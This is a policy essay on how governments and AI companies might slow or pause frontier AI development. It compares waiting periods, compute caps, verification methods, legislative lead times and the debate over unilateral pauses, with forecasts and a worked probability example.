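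Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with crude rules and move to subtler ones. Their simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Next, companies might have to use at least 70 percent of it for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Because of the publication requirement, auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company could use the 25 percent to make its models more capable, but its competitors would get the results too.

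The crudeness of automatic limits is therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent limit than a temporary one. A cap may be worth having for a year while researchers learn to assess risk, even if it causes a good deal of waste. If it then stays for decades because nobody replaces it, it could do far more harm than good.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development. A company may finish a new model and, depending on the rules, sell it, but researchers working to make future models more capable have to keep using older ones for a while. Anthropic's version lets researchers use the new model for safety and security work straight away.

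The delay is usually shorter than the wait, because research continues in the meantime. Suppose a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one did. If the company has to wait *w* months before using it, and the next model takes longer than that to build, the next model arrives later by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) months.

A three-month wait delays research by one and a half months if the new model would double the speed of research, and by 2.7 months if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, and much more when AI does most of it. In this important respect, a waiting period adapts to circumstances without any official having to judge how dangerous the new model is. The delays also add up from one model to the next.

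The formula is only a simplification, but it helps to make sense of the AI Futures Project's more elaborate forecasts.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
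| A six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Lifland reports medians for the first three measures. He stresses that the delays from the longer wait are highly uncertain, and thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The estimate for the cap is rough. Because the milestones differ, the estimates don't show that the cap is exactly six times as effective as the longer wait. The forecasters also favour a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and their case is helped by results that make his measures look weak and their own look strong. The estimates could still be right, but someone with other views should repeat the exercise.

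The assumptions are also generous. No law will impose a waiting period in January 2027. Amodei would apply one only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve its models in small steps, none of which looked significant, and never have to wait. Anthropic's experiment covers models that advance the frontier, and whether a model does so is also open to interpretation. A waiting period still needs some judgement, though less than a safety case.

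### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is for a different delay, that of dangerous AI. Anthropic may lose several weeks of its market lead while its researchers keep improving their algorithms and data. The model they eventually train would then be better than it would have been in November, which would make up for most of the lost time. Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later.

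Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead.

### Capping computing power for research

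*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to check. Each company would log every job it runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with which model. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and regularly publish the share of its computing power that went to each purpose. An independent auditor would verify the figures.

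In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research, 19 percent on customers, and only 4 percent on other research, such as safety. The rest is idle or runs filters against misuse. Capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power would cut it by about three quarters. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers, so the cap would cost less than switching them off. The cap would also leave existing products alone, which matters to people who value what AI already does.

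The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that many cases are borderline and that there is no crisp definition. They would have AI and people classify the computing jobs. If a company trains a model on its customers' conversations, the computing power used for those conversations would also count, since the company could otherwise hide research among its sales. Leicht thinks that limits on resources are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game.

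A cap on a share also loosens as a company's computing power grows. A company that cut research from 64 percent of its computing power to 15 would be back at its old level of research once its total computing power had grown a little more than fourfold. Westover mentions the alternative of limiting research to 10 percent of what companies were spending at the end of 2026. That cap would not rise as they bought more chips.

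Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail. They also think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to spend the year on a more durable arrangement. The cap would provide time to prepare, much as the signatories of the 2023 letter hoped a pause would.

But the published figures could easily be adopted without the cap. The figures are governance machinery and the cap is decisive action, and companies will find the figures much easier to accept. They could publish them for years without changing what they do. The figures could also increase the pressure for a cap, since a company can't easily claim to be pacing AI while reporting that it uses 64 percent of its chips to make AI more capable.

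### What an unprepared government might do

Leicht opposes a pause but expects politicians to want to slow AI fairly soon, whether or not they have a deal with China. Progress may frighten them, or there may be more accidents. He predicts that they will ask for a clever way to slow AI and, if nobody has one, choose something blunt. They might shut down one or two companies, ban new models, or make companies devote all their computing power to serving customers.

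He would rather have three kinds of limit ready and combine them in sequence: limits on resources, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it can make at a time. He thinks this could appeal even to people who want AI to advance quickly, because they should most fear a crackdown that comes close to nationalising the industry, and moderate pacing might prevent the sort of crisis that leads to one.

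His prediction is plausible but still only a prediction, and either side can use the possibility of a blunt measure as an argument. Leicht gives making companies spend all their computing power on customers as an example of bad policy, while Lifland and colleagues suggest it as a way to enforce a temporary halt. They think the US government could require some kind of pacing "with essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make it more effective and less costly. They and Leicht largely agree about what an unprepared government could do, but disagree about whether it would be a disaster or a reasonable start.

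### Designing against delay

An automatic rule requires legislators to make the difficult decision earlier. Those who promise to stop AI if it becomes dangerous can leave the sacrifices to their successors, whereas those who vote for a cap must accept them now. A cap is therefore likely to be harder to pass than a conditional promise, and a later legislature can still repeal it. Good design can keep a government from losing a year because nobody took the next step, but only if that government is willing to act.

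Legislators should fix a start date in advance, rather than make it depend on whether the technical work is finished. Suppose Congress required audited figures on computing power from April 2027 and a 15 percent cap from July. If the auditors were not ready by July, the law could let executives certify their own figures until the auditors were ready, with criminal penalties for lying. A known date also helps with diplomacy. Westover worries that a pause triggered by a safety case would take people by surprise and leave too little time for international coordination. Legislators can still postpone a date, as they did in Europe, but they have to do it openly.

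The law should also specify what happens if officials do nothing. Amodei's waiting period handles this well because a limit of 60 to 90 days would apply even if the agency never met, although a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Legislators could treat the government's power to block a model the same way, by keeping the model out of use until officials had finished examining it. A slow or hostile agency could then hold up a harmless model indefinitely. A fixed period for the decision, with one limited extension, would reduce that danger, though someone would still have to accept the risk of a wrong decision.

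Amodei would also make federal law a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which would largely avoid the gap in state rules that Khan warned about.

An expiry clause makes a crude limit easier to accept for people who fear that a temporary measure will become permanent. But if a cap ends after 18 months unless Congress renews it, opponents only have to wait and block the renewal. One precaution would be to set the cap's expiry date well after its replacement is due.

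Legislators could instead give the modest measure an expiry date. If a voluntary arrangement for evaluators ended on a set day and compulsory evaluation began the next day, nobody could cite the voluntary arrangement for years as proof that the problem was being dealt with.

Rehearsals can begin without a law. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. Others would learn more from it if the company published which projects it held back, how often researchers asked for exceptions, and whether its evaluators found any breaches. Larsen and Dean similarly argue that if companies have already built and tested a system for reporting their computing power, regulators can write rules for it faster.

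A simple test of a percentage cap would be to give two auditors the same month of a company's records and ask each, separately, what share went to capabilities research. If one said 15 percent and the other 30, the cap would not yet be enforceable. Legislators could then start with a rule that is easier to check, such as letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, while the auditors worked out why they disagreed.

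## What changes when little time remains

Whether there is time to prepare depends on when AI will automate its own research and how long the governance machinery takes to build. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their estimates of when that automation will happen much earlier.

### How soon AI might automate AI research

They were reacting mainly to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no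 clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which a lot of real research lacks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

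Five days later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Two of the forecasts below are from Anthropic and appear in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

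| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | Recursive self-improvement | About 60 percent likely by the end of 2028 |
| 4 June | Anthropic | AI that designs, trains and improves its successors by itself | Possible within two years |
| 16 August | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent likely before 2029 |
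| 10 November | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| 10 November | AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent likely before 2028 |

These milestones are different events, and none of them is a catastrophe. A company could have superhuman AI researchers and still let people decide what to build.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR's results surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive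 version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. They don't yet know why the model was wrong, which is a reason to be less sure of the new dates too. Because METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, those forecasts add little independent evidence to it.

Still, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts, the public and Todd himself had all expected less progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. If Anthropic's forecast of "within two years" slipped by the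 same proportion, it would mean two to six years, though this pattern in six-month predictions may not hold for longer ones.

Some people think even that is too soon. Fudan University quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who says that faster programming tools under human supervision are not recursive self-improvement, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks today's models lack the physical understanding they would need. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within at least the next three years. An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. A government would be unwise to assume it has five years, or to plan as though it certainly had only one.

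### How long the machinery takes

*Lead time* is the time between a decision to build or use a measure and when it takes effect. The components of a halt to AI development have very different lead times.

Some verification methods need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if countries let them in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

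Other methods would take much longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips. A simpler method, which would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, would limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer customers' questions but would be little use in a larger training run. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research first, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around monitoring on or beside the chips until much more work is done.

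These estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and AI may have sped up the engineering since then. It would help less with manufacturing and installing the devices, or with persuading a rival government to trust them.

Precedent is the best guide to how long laws and treaties take, and those times vary even more. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury asked for it. California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the governor vetoed the stronger bill it replaced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

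Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis and of the September 11 attacks as evidence that a severe threat can make even rivals cooperate fairly quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the missile crisis. But the agreement rested on negotiations that had begun in 1958, and it left out underground tests, the hardest kind to verify, because the three countries could not agree on how to inspect for them.

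The table gives rough judgements about what could be working after one, two and five years, assuming that governments want it.

| Measure | Basis for the judgement | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own training | OpenAI's partial stops in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Simple, with precedents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
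| Inspectors in large, known data centres | No new technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A law passed in a crisis | The 2008 bank rescue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A law passed in the ordinary way | SB 53 and the AI Act | Doubtful | Possibly | Probably |
| Limits on data passing between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Nearly two years before installation | No | Doubtful | Probably |
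| Secure new chips in most data centres | Years of research, then replacement | No | No | Possibly |
| A treaty between rivals | The test ban, ozone and climate | Only after a shock | Possibly | Possibly |

If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, there is too little time to finish preparing the complete governance system, since nobody will have replaced the world's AI chips by then. But a government could use an emergency law and some inspectors to stop training in the large data centres it already knows about. Several of the most useful tools may not be ready within two years, so a few months' delay in starting would matter most under a two-year forecast.

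Scher and Thiergart also note that greater access, such as letting inspectors walk through data centres, can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. They conclude that, with enough political will, governments could probably verify many agreements even if the need comes very soon. But governments that start late would have to ask each other for the kind of access they are least willing to give.

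Fudan University raises the different problem that AI models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated a pause. That would ruin an agreement about particular models but do less damage to a limit on computing power that officials could lower as algorithms improved.

Noticing a danger also takes time. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If AI is a year away from automating its own research, a government that waits for an outside opinion like this one could lose almost a third of the remaining time.

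### A worked example

It matters both how likely flexible governance is to be ready in time and how likely a halt is without it. A hypothetical example shows how these two chances interact.

Suppose that without preparation, a halt now has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30 percent chance of working. If there is no halt now, a later one has a 30 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20 percent chance of working. Preparation halves the chance of a halt now, to 5 percent. But if the preparations are finished in time, the chance of a later halt rises to 40 percent and its chance of working rises to 60 percent. If they aren't, those figures stay at 30 and 20 percent.

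In a second version, a halt now is much more realistic. It has a 30 percent chance of happening, and a 50 percent chance of working if it does. Preparation cuts the chance of it happening to 10 percent. Everything else is the same.

| | Halt now unlikely | Halt now a real prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Success without preparation | 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.084 | 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.192 |
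| Success with preparation that is late | 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.072 | 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.104 |
| Success with preparation that is ready | 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.243 | 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.266 |
| Chance of being ready at which preparation breaks even | (0.084 − 0.072) ÷ (0.243 − 0.072) ≈ 7 percent | (0.192 − 0.104) ÷ (0.266 − 0.104) ≈ 54 percent |

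In the first version, preparation is the better choice even if it will almost certainly be late, because it risks so little. In the second, it is the better choice only if it is more likely than not to finish in time. Two people with the same timelines could therefore disagree about preparation because one thinks a halt is politically possible this year and the other doesn't.

In December 2026, Congress was not close to banning anything and the British government had refused to, so the first version seems closer to the truth for national laws. But AI companies had recently paused parts of their own work. A campaign aimed at them, or at a state government, might be more likely to succeed.

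The model allows only one attempt at a halt. In reality, a failed halt might discredit the idea or frighten governments into building what had been missing. If a failure always led to later odds of 40 and 60 percent, the threshold in the second version would rise from 54 to about 69 percent, which favours acting now.

Short timelines are a reason to act at once, because the machinery is less likely to be ready in time. But they also leave less chance of improvising it later, which makes whatever is ready more valuable. Suppose that in the second version time is so short that an improvised halt later would always fail. The chance of being ready that preparation needs to be worthwhile then falls from 54 to 46 percent. But if the same shortage of time cuts the actual chance of being ready from 70 to 20 percent, preparation still goes from the better choice to the worse one. In the first version,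 a 20 percent chance would be more than enough.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first, to give negotiators time to talk with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume slowly, and Lifland would also look for ways to slow China down. This fallback is supposed to limit the damage.

The plan's main weakness is that the talks might last longer than the American lead. In a discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), StanislavKrym observed that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on an index that combines many benchmarks. An American model had first beaten that score on 23 April, six months earlier. One comparison of public models is weak evidence of what companies have in private, but even the test ban took longer than six months after the missile crisis.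 Chinese negotiators who wanted to catch up would have good reason to seem interested and keep talking. American officials would have to decide whether the Chinese were bargaining or stalling, and if they guessed wrong, they could lose the lead or wreck a deal that was within reach.

A short pause carries less risk. Abu Baker argues that the American companies could stop for about a month without endangering their lead, so they could start without an international agreement. A month is too short to negotiate a treaty, but it might be long enough to find out whether China would respond.

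Continuing to race would not necessarily protect the lead either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, the United States would give up less by pausing than the six-month gap suggests, but the objection is serious if American security is better than they think.

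A single company could also pause first. Irving argues that this is much easier than a coordinated halt, because the company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects and work out a stricter definition with others later. That removes most of the lead time. Pausing alone makes the problem of rivals worse, since the nearest competitor may be only weeks behind, but Irving's plan lets the company resume if nobody follows.

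### "Against SURA"

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) worries about what happens if attempts to win a pause fail. He uses SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") to mean the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that concerned employees should resign, with no plan for a world in which the race continues.

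Alexander would like a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and thinks people should work as hard as they can to get one. But he also wants them to keep a Plan C in reserve, in which the leading companies that care about alignment agree to pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead lasts. They spend that time on alignment research, using models on the brink of superintelligence. Just before less careful rivals catch up, they release a system they hope is safe. He admits this would be dangerous.

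The plans require different preparations. For Plan A, campaigners need to inform the public, educate politicians and develop verification. For Plan C, somebody has to convince companies of the danger, keep the convinced ones as far ahead as possible, and make sure they have good alignment teams and will stop when the time comes. Alexander complains that some campaigners would wreck Plan C for a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A, or for none. This is almost the reverse of the delay argument, because he fears that people who insist on decisive action now will ruin the preparations for the case where it doesn't happen.

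Decker agrees. He argues that safety takes money and time that only companies with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused, he thinks, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as racing. He compares it to the openly jingoistic case for American dominance in AI. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys conclude that they should build dangerous AI quickly, before the bad guys do. Any company or country can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

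Plan C also relies on a conditional pause at a very difficult time. The companies would have to recognise that the danger was imminent, agree with each other, and stop while their rivals gained on them. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree. If they did fail, they would have spent the preceding months bringing the danger closer. Such a plan could be fragile. Anthropic, for example, promises to delay development while it is well ahead, but the promise lapses if it thinks that lead has gone.

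Alexander is right that people who demand a halt should say what they would do if others kept going, but some of those he might seem to be criticising already have. Irving calls SURA a strawman because better proposals, like his own, say what happens if nobody else stops. The AI Futures Project also has a fallback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but thinks that most of the disputed actions help with both, and that only extreme forms of SURA are likely to do harm.

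### Preparing and acting in parallel

If the efforts are mostly complementary, the obvious answer is to press for a pause while building the means to carry one out. Barnett and Scher, who want the Off Switch because they favour a halt, lean towards this approach. A government that followed their advice could halt AI development as soon as it decided to, and campaigners could keep arguing for a halt while engineers worked on the chips.

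The risk is that governments will prepare for a pause without starting one, because ministers can fund verification research without upsetting anyone powerful, whereas a pause would provoke immediate opposition.

There are hints of this among campaigners too. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows AI. In many scenarios, he believes, only a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. He thinks most people doing nontechnical work in AI safety are not pursuing plans that could pay off that soon. He would have them persuade the companies directly, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. He would turn to Congress and the White House mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. This is one person's impression of his colleagues,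 but he values preparation and still thinks much of it is too slow.

Preparing flexible governance and pushing for a pause conflict less than they seem to when they need different people. An engineer who tests monitoring devices, for example, would probably not be an effective lobbyist in Sacramento. The two jobs mainly compete for senior staff, donors' money and legislators' attention, so an organisation that claims to do both should be able to say how much of each goes to the pause.

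### What is still worth preparing

With only months left, the easiest useful preparation is inside the AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends letting any staff member who fears an imminent, extreme risk trigger a short halt. Prolonging it would require approval from increasingly senior people. One named contact would be the only intermediary between the technical staff and the halt. The recommendations are meant for a single national or international project, but a company could adopt them within weeks and practise them a week later.

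The next steps would make it possible to define a halt and check compliance with it, and none of them requires a new chip. Jurkovic wants outside assessors to track how fast AI is improving, how much of the research it does, and what companies use their computing power for. He asks people at the companies to give those assessors as much access and staff time as they need. Governments could meanwhile put inspectors in the largest data centres and protect whistleblowers.

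Officials should also know which powers they already have. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites newspaper reports that OpenAI staggered the release of a model in June 2026 after the Trump administration asked it to, and released it more widely by 9 July. The government needed no new law to make that request, but the request delayed only the model's release, not its development, and a company can refuse a request. Al Ramiah and colleagues are encouraged by Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped to deliver Covid-19 vaccines within about a year by giving existing institutions new tasks. The programme is a good example of speed, but it was an easier case than a pause because the government was paying companies to make something they wanted to sell.

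For anything stronger, a short bill needs to be ready before the next serious incident. It should specify who can order a halt, which data centres the halt covers, and how it ends. A government with no rule for restarting will find it harder to persuade anyone to stop. Anthropic restored access to its Mythos model in the summer in stages that depended on evidence. *The Law of Stop* finds that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of reopening.

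Diplomats can also make a small start. Amodei has welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't provide verification, but two governments trying to arrange a pause within a few weeks will need an established way to contact each other.

Some work that takes longer than a year is still worth doing, because a crude halt might hold for a year or two with inspectors and interviews but would then need better tools to last. Scher and Thiergart name several that somebody must begin early, including monitoring devices, data centres that rival countries both trust, and chips that can run models but not train them. Work on these in 2026 cannot produce a halt in 2027, but it could determine whether one lasts into 2029. Dropping such work would be right if the only possible outcomes were a lasting solution in 2027 or a catastrophe.
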